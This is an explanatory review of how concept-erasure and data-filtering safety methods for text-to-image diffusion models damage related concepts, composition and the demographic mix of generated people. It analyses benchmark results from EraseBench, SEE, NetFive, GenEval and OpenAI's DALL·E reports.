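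For four of the targets, the researchers also had a vision-language model answer questions about 6,246 images. The average score for prompts without the target fell from 77.6 to 74.3 with UCE, 67.9 with MACE and 68.6 with AdvUnlearn. But AdvUnlearn did better than UCE on whether a visually similar object was present at all, scoring 83.1 percent against 80.3 (the base model scored 89.0). UCE had scored higher than AdvUnlearn with CLIP, although on a larger set of targets.

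Erasing "cat" can also lower the quality of a model's tigers, even when they are still recognizable. Amara and colleagues used a model trained on human feedback to score images for distortion, with higher scores for less distorted images. After "cat" was erased, the score for related animals fell from 87.7 to 72.4 with UCE, 73.5 with MACE and 74.6 with AdvUnlearn. UCE had the lowest score, though it had seemed almost harmless when CLIP was used only to identify the animal. Eleven participants also compared 50 pairs of images from the base model and from models edited with UCE. They tended to prefer the base model's images for quality and lack of distortion, but were closer to neutral on which image better matched its label.

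Adding unrelated things such as houses and boats to the retain set didn't prevent the distortions. Adding tigers, panthers and other relatives one by one improved the pictures of relatives but didn't fully restore them, and cats began to reappear as the number of protected relatives grew. The evidence is example images rather than counts, so it can't show how steep this trade-off is.

EraseBench also covers targets closer to the usual purpose of safety interventions. It tests whether erasing "nudity" affects the Venus de Milo, and whether erasing "bikini" affects gymnasts' clothing. The paper reports only a combined score for these tests, the harmonic mean of target removal, paraphrase removal and accuracy on related concepts, so a developer can't tell from it whether the model can still generate the Venus de Milo. For example, Receler's score of 68 on visually similar concepts could mean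 that it removed the target and its paraphrases completely, with 42 percent accuracy on related concepts, or that it removed 60 percent of each, with 95 percent accuracy.

### Damage at different distances

EraseBench groups related concepts by type, whereas Saha and colleagues measured how the damage changes with a concept's distance from the target. Their benchmark, SEE, has 79 objects and uses prompts that combine them with sizes, colours and materials. One measure of distance is the cosine similarity between the CLIP text vectors of the target and the other concept. The other is an edit distance, the number of attributes that must be added, removed or swapped to turn one description into the other. For example, "small red car" is one edit from "red car" and two from "large blue car", because both the size and colour change.

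Four judges scored the images: CLIP and three vision-language models. The table gives the range of their results.

| | Target still appears | Preserve accuracy | Attribute leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 92–93% | 92% | 35–36% |
| UCE | 29–30% | 65–68% | 52–54% |
| RECE | 23–24% | 58–60% | 57–58% |
| MACE | 26–29% | 55–58% | 59% |
| AdvUnlearn | 25% | 55–57% | 60–61% |
| ESD | 31–34% | 53–56% | 61–62% |
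| SPM | 32–35% | 53–55% | 61–62% |

Accuracy on the concepts meant to be preserved fell by 25 to 39 points, and concepts closer to the target, by either measure of distance, lost more. The choice of judge makes little difference to the size of the drop because the judges agree closely, although they can make the same mistakes. The paper reports similar results for four of the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1.

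Closeness in meaning doesn't always predict what the model loses. Erasing a broad category such as "vehicle" should also remove its members, such as cars, but 92 to 95 percent of the images for prompts naming particular vehicles still showed a vehicle, compared with 96 percent before the erasure. Meanwhile, erasing "cup" damaged images of wine glasses, which it should have left alone. The edits seem to depend on the words in a prompt and the features those words activate, rather than on a hierarchy of categories.

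The average drop in preserve accuracy, 25 to 39 points, is too large to come from related objects alone. Preserve accuracy covers everything except the target, so for "cup" it includes bicycles and giraffes. Only six of the other 78 objects are kitchen items. If erasure had destroyed all six and spared the rest, preserve accuracy would have fallen by about 7 points. For the largest categories, which have ten members, the drop would be about 11. Erasure must therefore have damaged many objects in other categories too, which doesn't fit EraseBench's finding that houses and balloons stayed intact.

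The attributes may explain part of the difference. Some of SEE's targets combine an object with an attribute, and erasing "blue couch" may also affect the word "blue", which appears in a quarter of all the prompts. In the researchers' examples, erasing "blue couch" stopped the models from producing a blue chair, and erasing "green broccoli" stopped them from producing a green handbag. If the judges rejected handbags of the wrong colour, some of the measured drop reflects lost control over colour rather than a lost ability to produce handbags. But erasing "large bed" also spoiled "red clock", which shares no attribute with it. Separate results for prompts without attributes would show how much of the drop remains for plain handbags and clocks.

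### When the colour moves to another object

The last column of the table measures a different side effect, attribute leakage, which produced the blue plant after the erasure of "couch". Saha and colleagues used prompts that give the target an attribute and then name another object, and measured how often the other object took on that attribute. This happened in 35 to 36 percent of the base model's images and in 52 to 62 percent of images after erasure.

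The model's attention maps, which show the parts of the picture that each word influences, suggest how this happens. In one example, the word "wooden" influenced a bench before erasure. After erasure removed the bench, "wooden" was still in the prompt and influenced a bird instead, and the model drew a wooden bird.

Leakage was most common for size, where CLIP detected it in 67 to 76 percent of images for the four methods reported, but the base model already scored 55 percent. Leakage for colour rose more, from 20 percent to between 46 and 50. The colour increase is probably also more trustworthy, because judgements of size depend on nearby objects and judgements of colour don't. If a couch disappears and the doughnut beside it fills the frame, a judge may call the doughnut large even though no attribute has moved.

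Comparing the result with all of the base model's images probably overstates the effect. Under the ideal distribution defined earlier, a perfect intervention would keep only the base model's images without a couch. In those images, the base model may already have attached "blue" to the plant more often than usual, because it did not draw the couch that was supposed to be blue. The leakage rate among these couchless images would be a better baseline than the 35 to 36 percent for all images.

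### Concepts that suffer whatever is erased

Bui and colleagues measured how erasing one concept damages another, for pairs of concepts. Their test set, NetFive, has 25 concepts in five groups: dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment. To build each group, they generated 500 images of one concept, such as the English springer, and ran them through ResNet-50, an image classifier. They then chose related concepts from the classes that appeared most often in its top ten predictions. The Clumber spaniel was in the top ten for 315 of the 500 springer images, and the Border collie for 39.

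They erased one concept at a time by mapping it to an empty prompt. For each of the 25 concepts, they then generated 500 images and counted how many had the right label among the classifier's five best guesses. If $G_0(j)$ is that share for concept $j$ in the base model and $G_e(j)$ the share after the erasure of concept $e$, the damage is

$$\Delta(e, j) = G_0(j) - G_e(j)$$

The results can be drawn as a graph in which each concept is a point and each $\Delta$ is an arrow between two points. Most of the strong arrows connected concepts in the same group. Erasing the English springer removed it entirely and clearly reduced the scores of the other dogs, while most of the vehicles, instruments and buildings kept theirs. The graph was also asymmetric, so erasing A could damage B more than erasing B damaged A. The formula for closed-form edits allows for this because it includes the distance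 from the erased word to its replacement, which can differ between A and B even though their similarity is the same in both directions.

Two concepts, "bell cote" (a small structure that holds a church bell) and "oboe", were exceptions to the pattern. They lost accuracy no matter what the researchers erased, including Taylor Swift, Van Gogh, guns and nudity. The base model was already bad at both, scoring roughly 60 to 80 percent when most other concepts scored near 100. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the vulnerable concepts were "bell cote" and "projector", which also had low scores to begin with.

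One plausible explanation is that every erasure disturbs the model slightly, but the effect shows only in concepts the model already draws unreliably. This would happen if the quality of a concept's pictures followed a bell curve and the classifier recognised the object only when quality passed a threshold. An erasure that lowered the quality of every picture by half a standard deviation would then reduce recognition from 99.9 percent to about 99.5 for one concept, but from 60 percent to about 40 for another.

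The damage may be less local than the graph suggests, because the test counts an image as correct if any of the classifier's five best guesses is right. With scores near 100 percent, such a generous test can't detect small losses. When Bui and colleagues used stricter measures, such as the classifier's confidence, they found weak effects on other concepts too. They still conclude that strong effects are local, and the data seem to support that. To test whether relatedness matters, an evaluator should compare related and unrelated concepts that the base model draws equally well. Otherwise, the damage could look widespread if the unrelated group includes concepts the model draws less well, such as an oboe, or confined if it includes easier ones, such as a house.

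The choice of replacement also matters a lot. Bui and colleagues erased the same concept with seven replacements. A synonym caused the least damage but barely erased the concept. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as an empty prompt. A broader term, such as "dog" for the English springer, still harmed the other breeds. The best choice was a closely related concept that isn't a synonym, such as the Clumber spaniel. This fits the formula, because a nearby replacement requires a smaller shift.

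A method called AGE searches for such replacements automatically. In one test, it erased five easily recognised objects at once, and the model was then checked on five others. The base model drew those other five correctly in 97.6 percent of images. After erasure, the figure was 95.6 percent with AGE, compared with 56.1 with ESD and 49.5 with UCE. AGE also removed more of the targets than ESD did. Much of the damage in earlier tests may therefore come from poor replacements rather than from erasure itself. However, the five other objects weren't close relatives of the erased ones, so the result is less informative about whether a developer could remove one spaniel breed and keep the rest.

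UCE's poor result here is surprising, since it did the least damage in both EraseBench and SEE. The number of targets may be the reason. When Bui and colleagues used UCE to erase all 25 NetFive concepts at once, accuracy on 75 other concepts fell from 96.8 to 0.1 percent, so the model could draw almost none of them. With ESD, accuracy fell by about 36 points on 25 similar concepts and by about 19 on 50 unrelated ones. Damage that looks limited to related concepts after one erasure can spread to unrelated ones after many, so a developer who needs to remove hundreds of characters can't rely on tests that remove one.

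### Choosing the related concepts

These studies define "related" differently, which affects what they find. For EraseBench, Amara and colleagues asked a language model for concepts entangled with the target and had people check the list. The resulting pairs are ones users would recognise, including some, such as lock and key, that look nothing alike. After Receler erased "lock", accuracy on "key" fell from 98 to 30 percent, a loss that a test limited to visually similar concepts would probably have missed. But the checkers removed concepts that models consistently struggled to draw, so the benchmark has few of the fragile concepts that were damaged most in NetFive. It also misses damage to concepts that neither the language model nor the checkers suggested.

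SEE avoids that problem by testing every object in its collection, however near or far it is from the erased concept. It measures distance with the same kind of text encoder that Stable Diffusion uses, so it should capture damage that spreads through similar words. But things that look alike will count as far apart if their names are dissimilar. The collection consists of everyday objects and leaves out people, artists and cartoon characters, which are among the most common targets of real interventions.

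NetFive selects related concepts using a classifier's output on the base model's pictures, not the concepts' names. This can reveal visual similarities that people would overlook. However, the same kind of classifier also scores the results. It already tends to confuse related concepts, and a picture passes if the correct label is among the classifier's top five guesses. If a damaged model drew a generic spaniel for every spaniel prompt, many of those pictures might still pass.

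All three approaches found that erasing a concept does more damage, on average, to closely related ones, which makes the pattern fairly convincing. That doesn't mean similarity can predict the damage to a particular concept, and *I-CARE*, which tested every concept against every other, found it a poor general predictor. An evaluator with a limited budget could choose some test concepts by each of the three methods and draw the rest at random, including some that the base model has difficulty generating. The evaluator can estimate how much damage the other choices would miss only by including the random ones.

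## Does erasing a concept damage unrelated abilities?

Papers that introduce an erasure method usually report that it preserves the model's general quality. They often support this with FID and CLIP scores on thousands of everyday captions, typically from COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs. But a model can keep a good FID after losing much of its ability to draw two objects in one picture.

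### The usual evidence

In 2023, Schramowski and colleagues wrote that the steering method Safe Latent Diffusion had "no adverse effect on overall image quality or text alignment". But on 30,000 COCO captions, FID worsened from 14.43 without steering to 15.81 at the weakest setting and 18.76 at the strongest. The match between image and caption, measured with CLIP, barely changed.

Schramowski and colleagues gave more weight to a user study, because FID doesn't always match what people prefer. Participants rated the steered image as equal or better in quality about 63 percent of the time, and as an equal or better match to the prompt about 60 percent of the time. They concluded that people slightly preferred the steered images. But these figures count ties in favour of steering. Since about 37 percent of judgments favoured the original's quality, more favoured steering only if ties made up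 less than about a quarter, or less than about a fifth for the match to the prompt. The study is decent evidence that steering didn't ruin the pictures, but it doesn't establish that people preferred them.

In a later test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Moon and colleagues also found that Safe Latent Diffusion raised FID by about three points.

FID has influenced how developers build these methods as well as how they test them. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024), which introduced AdvUnlearn, reports that simply adding adversarial prompts to ESD made the images notably worse, and uses FID to show that AdvUnlearn's retain set restores their quality. A developer who adjusts a method until its FID recovers may still leave other abilities damaged.

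*Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) compares its method with eleven others. It still measures general usefulness by FID and CLIP score on 30,000 COCO captions, but adds a separate score for harmless things that often appear alongside the target.

### What FID misses

*Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) tested composition, the ability to combine several things in one picture with the right colours, numbers and positions. It compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 17 versions treated to remove nudity. All 17 were tested on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark that scores eight skills, including colour, texture, counting and spatial relations, from 0 to 1. Twelve were also tested on five of the six tasks in GenEval, a benchmark scored by an object detector.

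The researchers excluded prompts that explicitly contained the target, so a systematic drop in the scores is a side effect.

To measure erasure, they used 200 prompts that had led the base model to produce nudity. They also had ChatGPT rewrite each prompt without the nudity, for example changing "a naked man" to "a man". A question-answering judge scored the results. The table shows 11 of the 17 versions, and its last three columns give the change from the base model's score.

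| | Nudity removed | FID | T2I-CompBench++ | GenEval | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0% | 17.87 | (0.321) | (0.459) | (0.273) |
| SPM | 59.0% | 18.04 | +0.4% | +0.9% | −2.9% |
| UCE | 93.5% | 18.24 | +1.2% | −4.1% | −1.8% |
| ACE | 99.5% | 18.34 | 0.0% | +1.5% | −14.7% |
| ResAlign-u | 100% | 18.49 | −2.8% | not tested | −11.4% |
| EAP | 93.0% | 17.46 | −6.7% | −8.6% | −2.9% |
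| ESD | 93.0% | 17.96 | −10.5% | −11.1% | −9.2% |
| MACE | 89.5% | 18.82 | −16.6% | −15.9% | −36.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | 18.48 | −36.6% | −10.2% | −64.5% |
| SalUn | 100% | 22.97 | −48.2% | −70.2% | −74.4% |
| Scissorhands | 100% | 49.49 | −63.2% | −96.5% | −80.6% |
| EraseDiff | 100% | 73.11 | −83.7% | −96.5% | −92.7% |

AdvUnlearn and ResAlign-u have almost identical FIDs, 18.48 and 18.49, both close to the base model's 17.87. But AdvUnlearn lost more than a third of its T2I-CompBench++ score, while ResAlign-u lost less than 3 percent. EAP's FID was better than the base model's, even though EAP scored lower than the base model on both composition benchmarks. FID revealed the near collapse of Scissorhands and EraseDiff, so it can still detect ruined models. It is much less useful for detecting partial losses, because its calculation does not use the prompts.

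AdvUnlearn's drop in performance also differs greatly between the two composition benchmarks. Much of the average GenEval score comes from easy single-object tasks, where AdvUnlearn drew the requested object in 93.1 percent of images, compared with 92.5 percent for the base model. With two objects, it succeeded in only 19.9 percent of images, compared with 35.1 percent for the base model. GenEval uses 99 two-object prompts with four images each, so AdvUnlearn got 79 images right and the base model got 139. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

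The results for colour fit the same pattern. AdvUnlearn's score fell by 8 percent on GenEval's colour task, which names one object per prompt, and by 52 percent on the colour prompts in T2I-CompBench++, which often name two. Komaei Koma and colleagues examined the images and found that AdvUnlearn often left out the first object when a prompt named several. This may be partly due to its safeguard, which trains the model on retain prompts that seem to have been based on COCO. If most of those prompts named a single object, the training would have protected the model's ability to draw single objects but done little for pairs.

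### Is the damage the price of thorough erasure?

Methods that erase more do not always damage composition more, although Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between the two. The four versions with the lowest T2I-CompBench++ scores removed nudity from all 200 test images, but so did ResAlign-u, and ACE removed it from 199 without lowering either average composition score. MACE erased less than UCE but damaged composition far more.

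Across all 17 versions, the rank correlation between erasure success and the T2I-CompBench++ score, calculated from the published figures, is about −0.33. Without AdvUnlearn, SalUn, Scissorhands and EraseDiff, the correlation for the remaining 13 is about +0.27. Neither correlation is statistically significant with so few methods, but the trade-off seems to come mainly from those four.

EraseDiff's perfect erasure score means very little. It drew the requested object in only 5.6 percent of GenEval's single-object images, and a model that can hardly draw anything will also fail to draw nudity. Komaei Koma and colleagues make the same point with an imaginary model that produces only black images. AdvUnlearn is harder to judge because its developers designed it to resist adversarial prompts. The 200 ordinary prompts don't measure that resistance, so some of the damage may be a side effect of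 achieving a benefit that the table doesn't show.

The three methods that seem to do no harm also have weaknesses. SPM left nudity in 41 percent of the test images, so it may have preserved the model partly by changing little. UCE's average on T2I-CompBench++ rose because a gain of 16 percent on shape offset a loss of 22 percent on two-dimensional positions. On GenEval, its two-object success fell from 35.1 to 26.8 percent. ACE is the most convincing of the three because it scored 34.3 percent on two objects and erased nudity almost completely. But its score on the rewritten prompts fell by 15 percent, which suggests that it damaged pictures of people or other content close to nudity.

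These results suggest that erasure does not have to damage composition. Some developers now try to protect composition directly. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the encoded prompt during the early denoising steps, when the layout and the matching of attributes to objects are still taking shape. The adjustment moves each surviving adjective and its noun closer together and away from what remains of the target concept. This could help prevent attribute leakage, in which an erased object's colour or material appears on something else in the picture.

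### When the base model already fails

GenEval's position task asks for one object above, below, or to the left or right of another. Komaei Koma and colleagues report that UCE reduced the score by 38.5 percent, which sounds like serious damage. But the base model's score was only 0.033. According to *GenEval*, the task has 100 prompts with four images each, or 400 images in total. The published changes all correspond to whole numbers of images out of 400:

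| Model | Correct images | Published change |
|---|---|---|
| SPM, EAP | 14 | +7.7% |
| Base model | 13 | |
| ACE, FMN | 11 | −15.4% |
| ESD | 9 | −30.8% |
| UCE, Receler, AdvUnlearn, SalUn | 8 | −38.5% |
| MACE | 4 | −69.2% |
| Scissorhands, EraseDiff | 0 | −100% |

The 38.5 percent loss is a fall from 13 correct images to 8, and the 7.7 percent gain is a single extra image. Even if the base model also succeeded on all eight of the prompt and seed pairs behind the remaining successes, the exact test would give a p-value of 0.06, and less overlap would make it higher. An evaluator would need about 2,600 independent images per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true fall from 3.25 to 2 percent.

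This is a floor effect. The base model does so badly on position that its score can barely fall further, so the test can't distinguish mild damage from severe damage. UCE and SalUn have the same position score, although UCE draws a single object correctly in 93 percent of images and SalUn in only 33 percent.

The base model's score is also uncertain. The original GenEval paper gives Stable Diffusion 1.4 a score of 0.01 on position, or about four correct images. The two papers' results for the base model therefore differ by about nine images, more than the five-image difference between UCE and the base model. Different settings may explain some of the gap between the papers, since they also report different counting scores, 0.35 and 0.28.

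Percentages can also mislead in T2I-CompBench++. Komaei Koma and colleagues identify two-dimensional position as the most fragile skill, with an average loss of 41 percent compared with 29 percent for colour. (Averages recalculated from the 17 published rows are slightly lower, at about 38 and 26 percent.) But colour lost more than twice as much in absolute terms, falling by 0.105 from 0.357, while position fell by 0.048 from 0.117. Which skill suffers more depends on whether the loss is measured in percent or in points, so papers should report the original scores and the number of images alongside any percentage.

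Conversely, a skill can look robust if even poor pictures score well. The average loss for non-spatial relations, such as one person talking to another, was under 7 percent. But EraseDiff, which kept only 3 percent of its colour score, still kept 64 percent of its score in this category. Apparently, pictures that show little of what the prompt describes can still score fairly high. CLIP scores behave this way, and the benchmark probably uses them for this category.

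### Quality and prompt alignment

Moon and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with their Holistic Unlearning Benchmark. It covers 33 target concepts: ten celebrities, ten artistic styles, ten examples of intellectual property such as cartoon characters, and three kinds of unsafe content.

The benchmark tests image quality separately from alignment, or how well an image matches its prompt. The researchers generated images from COCO captions, then measured quality with FID and alignment with ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences. ImageReward scores can be negative, and higher is better. In a third test, they used prompts that named the target concept along with other things and checked how many of the others appeared. They left out unsafe content, which tends to affect the whole scene. The table averages the results across the categories.

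| | Target still appears | FID | ImageReward | Other things shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.9% | 13.2 | 0.172 | 56.4% |
| UCE | 25.0% | 13.8 | 0.193 | 57.7% |
| Concept Ablation | 30.1% | 14.2 | 0.127 | 60.1% |
| ESD | 14.3% | 14.5 | −0.082 | 54.8% |
| Receler | 8.6% | 15.2 | 0.006 | 49.7% |
| MACE | 14.8% | 15.3 | −0.345 | 56.6% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 22.8% | 16.6 | 0.077 | 56.9% |
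| Selective Amnesia | 17.3% | 32.6 | −0.322 | 50.8% |

FID and ImageReward rank the methods differently. Of the seven, Safe Latent Diffusion has the second-worst FID but the third-best alignment by ImageReward. After MACE erased celebrities, the model's FID improved slightly, from 13.2 to 13.0, but its ImageReward score fell from 0.172 to 0.010. Erasing styles or characters gave almost the same result. Komaei Koma and colleagues found a similar pattern with AdvUnlearn, though they used different targets and a different measure of what FID misses.

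MACE did much worse after erasing unsafe content, with an FID of 22.2 and an ImageReward score of −1.403. This had little effect on its average FID of 13.3 across individual concepts, because unsafe content carried little weight in that average. A developer who relied on the average when choosing MACE to remove nudity or violence would have missed the most relevant result.

In the last column, four of the treated models included more of the other requested items than the base model did. Moon and colleagues suggest that the target makes a scene harder to compose, so removing it makes the rest easier to draw. The base model's score is therefore too low a baseline for this test, because a treated model could get worse at composing scenes and still match it.

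No method did best on everything. Receler ranked first at removing the target, including when the prompts were adversarial or in other languages, but last at showing the other things in a prompt. UCE ranked first on quality and alignment but sixth at removing the target. After UCE erased unsafe content, prompts written to elicit it still produced it in 60.3 percent of images, compared with 64.7 percent for the base model. Moon and colleagues used different prompts, a broader target and a different classifier from those in the nudity test, which may explain why UCE had a 93.5 percent success rate in that test.

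Moon and colleagues also average each method's rank over nine measures. UCE comes first at 2.8 and Receler second at 3.3. Six of the nine measures favor preserving the model or using little computing time. The untreated model erases nothing, yet if it were included as an eighth method, it would rank second to UCE, with an average of about 3.9. The results for each measure are more useful than the average, because a developer can set a minimum level of erasure and then compare side effects among the methods that reach it.

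Another way to separate related from unrelated damage is to erase one kind of concept and test another. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) does this with UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of objects drawn in different artistic styles. It erases Van Gogh's style, then gives one score for other styles, such as Monet's, and another for objects, such as dogs. These scores can show whether erasing a style makes the model worse at drawing objects, but not whether it still puts two objects in the right places.

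### Flux and Stable Diffusion 3

All the results so far in this section come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, and they may not carry over to newer generators. Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, for example, use a different kind of neural network, a transformer, and a training method called flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction in which to change an unfinished picture rather than the noise in it.

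Very little is known about how erasure affects composition in these newer systems. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, list 22 earlier methods and the generators they support. Nineteen support the first version of Stable Diffusion, five support Flux and one supports Stable Diffusion 3. A method counts as supporting a generator if its paper tested that generator or its official code supports it, so a method can be counted even if nobody has measured its side effects on that generator. *eval-unlearn* (2026), a benchmarking framework, leaves even Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL to future work.

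The available tests on flow-matching models mostly repeat the older approach. *SHIFT* reports results for two methods that remove nudity from a fast version of Flux, using 5,000 COCO captions to measure quality:

| | Nudity detections | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux | 612 | 31.63 | 31.59 |
| ESD | 426 | 31.88 | 30.86 |
| EraseAnything | 408 | 32.89 | 31.35 |

The changes in quality look small, but the erasure also looks limited, since about two-thirds of the nudity detections remained. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how thorough erasure would affect Flux.

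Other researchers check individual objects. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) erases ten objects one at a time and tests whether the model can still draw the other nine, using 500 images per object and a single prompt template. It reports high accuracy on the remaining objects, and also measures FID and CLIP score on 10,000 COCO captions. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) adapts several older methods to Flux and also uses a classifier to check unrelated concepts. AdvUnlearn would probably show almost no damage on a test like this, since applying it to Stable Diffusion 1.4 did not reduce the model's ability to draw single objects.

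Newer systems should make damage to composition easier to detect. *RAISE* (2026), which uses extra computation to refine images for difficult prompts, scores 0.94 overall on GenEval and 100 percent on its two-object task. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.42 overall in the original GenEval paper. When a base model usually succeeds, its score has far more room to fall, so a few hundred images could reveal a moderate side effect that would be undetectable in a model that gets only 13 of 400 right.

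## How do safety interventions change who appears in the images?

Filtering sexual pictures out of the training data can leave a model with fewer pictures of women. OpenAI discovered this while preparing its image generator DALL·E 2 and described it in *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022).

To check that its filters for sexual and violent images worked, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier text-to-image model. Both had the same hyperparameters (settings such as network size and learning rate), but one was trained on the full dataset and the other only on images that passed the filters. The filtered model generally produced less explicit or graphic content when prompted for it. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more men than women, while the filtered model generated almost only men.

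Hardly any pictures of chief executives are pornographic or gory, so any change the filter caused here is a side effect. Its size is unknown because OpenAI didn't publish how many images it generated or how many of them showed women. The comparison also used only one model of each kind, so variation between training runs may explain part of the difference.

### What the filters removed

OpenAI next counted words in the captions of both datasets. This took only a few minutes for hundreds of millions of captions. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14 percent and of "man" by 6 percent.

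OpenAI suggested two causes. The dataset might show women in sexual contexts more often than men, even if it contained equal numbers of both. A perfect filter would then still remove more images of women. The classifiers behind the filters might also be biased and wrongly flag more harmless images of women. The filters removed about 5 percent of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke no content policy, because OpenAI had tuned the filters to miss as little as possible. It didn't report how many of these wrongly removed images showed women.

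The change in the caption counts seems too small to explain the change in the CEO pictures. If "woman" and "man" had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would still make up 47.8 percent of their combined uses afterwards. If 25 percent of the training pictures of CEOs had shown women, and the filters had removed pictures of female and male CEOs at the same rates as the words "woman" and "man", the share of women would have fallen only to 23.4 percent. Either the filters removed pictures of female CEOs at a much higher rate than pictures of women in general, or something in the training made the shift larger.

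The count may also have used the wrong captions. A caption with the word "woman" states gender, but the prompt "a ceo" doesn't. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) found that this difference matters a lot. The paper compared Stable Diffusion's pictures for 62 occupations with training pictures whose captions named the same occupations. At first, the model seemed to exaggerate the gender imbalance in its training data by 12.57 percentage points on average.

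Captions tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. Of the training pictures of female mechanics, 68 percent had captions that stated the gender, compared with 30 percent for male mechanics. When Seshadri and colleagues left out all captions that stated a gender, the model's apparent exaggeration of gender imbalances in the training data fell to 8.66 points. When they used the training captions as prompts, it fell to 0.68. Women appeared in 25 percent of the training pictures of engineers, but in only 10 percent of those whose captions gave no gender. They also appeared in 10 percent of the generated pictures of engineers. A filter could therefore leave the total number of women almost unchanged and still remove many of the pictures of women whose captions give no gender, which matter most for a neutral prompt.

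### Repairing the imbalance by reweighting

OpenAI tried to correct the shift by giving some of the images left after filtering more weight during training. Its example was a dataset of half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 75 percent of the dogs and 50 percent of the cats, two-thirds of the remaining pictures show cats, and a model trained on them will probably draw too many cats. Counting every dog picture twice restores the balance.

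To avoid choosing such categories by hand, OpenAI trained a classifier on equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets, and had it guess which dataset each image came from. The weight of an image $x$ is then

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives an 80 percent probability that an image came from the unfiltered dataset, the image's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. In the cat-and-dog example, dogs make up half of the unfiltered dataset and a third of the filtered one. A classifier that recognises only the species would give each dog a weight of 1.5 and each cat a weight of 0.75, so a dog would count twice as much as a cat.

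OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak, because a powerful one might learn the filter's exact rule. It would then give every image that passed the filter, cat or dog, the same weight, and the imbalance would remain. In the example, that weight would be 0.375, because the filter kept 37.5 percent of all images. OpenAI used a small CLIP model with a linear probe, a classifier that only computes a weighted sum of CLIP's features. This was meant to capture the broad categories that the filter affected without reproducing the filter itself.

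OpenAI then checked the repair on both generated images and captions:

| | Images generated by the models | Captions in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| After filtering | "A ceo" gave almost only men | "Woman" fell by 14%, "man" by 6% |
| After reweighting | Much closer to the unfiltered model on known biased examples | Both words within about 1% of their original frequency |

The caption figures are precise, but they test the weights rather than a model. OpenAI simply counted the words again, multiplying each occurrence by the weight of its image. One word ended 1 percent below its original frequency and the other 1 percent above. (The post seems to list the two words in the wrong order here, so it's unclear which was which.)

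To check the generated images, OpenAI trained the filtered model further with the new weights and retested prompts where it had already found bias. Prompts picked for their bad results will often give better ones the second time, even without a fix, so new prompts would have been a stricter test. OpenAI again gave no image counts.

Reweighting also sets a different standard from the ideal distribution. In the earlier example of people sunbathing, removing the nude images reduced the share of women from 60 to 50 percent, which is the correct result under the ideal distribution. Reweighting would bring the share back to 60 percent by giving the images of clothed women more weight. The two standards give nearly the same result for "a ceo", where there is almost nothing to remove, but different results for prompts that often produce the target. An evaluator therefore has to choose one before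 deciding whether a 10-point shift is a side effect.

### Looser filters for DALL·E 3

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) says the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent training images and added narrower ones for particularly important kinds, such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery. This enlarged the training set and, according to OpenAI, reduced the model's bias against generating women, who had been over-represented among the sexual images that the earlier filters removed.

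The card gives no figures for the share of women before and after the change, but it reports that the people in images from an early trial were mostly white, young and female. The skew toward women may be an overcorrection caused by the looser filters, but it may also have arisen because users asked for women more often or because DALL·E 3 differed from DALL·E 2 in many other ways. To measure the effect of the looser filters, OpenAI would have needed to train another version of DALL·E 3 with the old filters.

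Safeguards applied after an image is generated can also change who appears. Early versions of DALL·E 3 sometimes made suggestive pictures from innocent prompts, such as one about a picnic in a park, and OpenAI noticed this particularly in pictures of women. It added a step that regenerates any picture a classifier flags as racy, steering the new attempt away from whatever triggered the flag. If the new picture sometimes shows a man instead of a woman, the share of women will fall even though no request fails. OpenAI reports that unintended suggestive content fell to 0.7 percent on a set of adversarial prompts, but it does not report whether the mix of people changed.

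### Measuring who appears

Studies of the demographic mix of generated images usually begin with neutral prompts, which mention a person but not their gender or ethnicity. Seshadri and colleagues used four such prompts for each occupation, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 images from each. Small changes in wording had large effects, so evaluators need to use several wordings. For example, "A portrait photo of an attorney" gave mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" gave mostly women.

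It also helps to include occupations for which the model generates a fairly even mix of men and women. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) still lists "CEO" and "engineer" among the prompts that image models associate mostly with men. Images for such prompts can include so few women to begin with that a further drop is hard to detect, which is known as a floor effect.

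A judge must then label the people in the images. A generated person has no real gender or ethnicity, so the judge can only record how the person appears. Seshadri and colleagues kept only images in which a detector found exactly one face, used CLIP to label each person as male or female, and then discarded images where CLIP's confidence was below 90 percent. They note that this leaves out non-binary people, but argue that guessing non-binary gender from appearance would risk misrepresenting them.

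CLIP labels gender correctly in more than 95 percent of the photographs in FairFace, a collection of labelled faces. Even so, its errors can distort the results when one gender is rare. If a classifier is right 95 percent of the time for both men and women, and 3 percent of the people in a model's images are women, the measured share would be 7.7 percent. A true fall from 10 to 3 percent would be measured as a fall from 14 to 7.7 percent.

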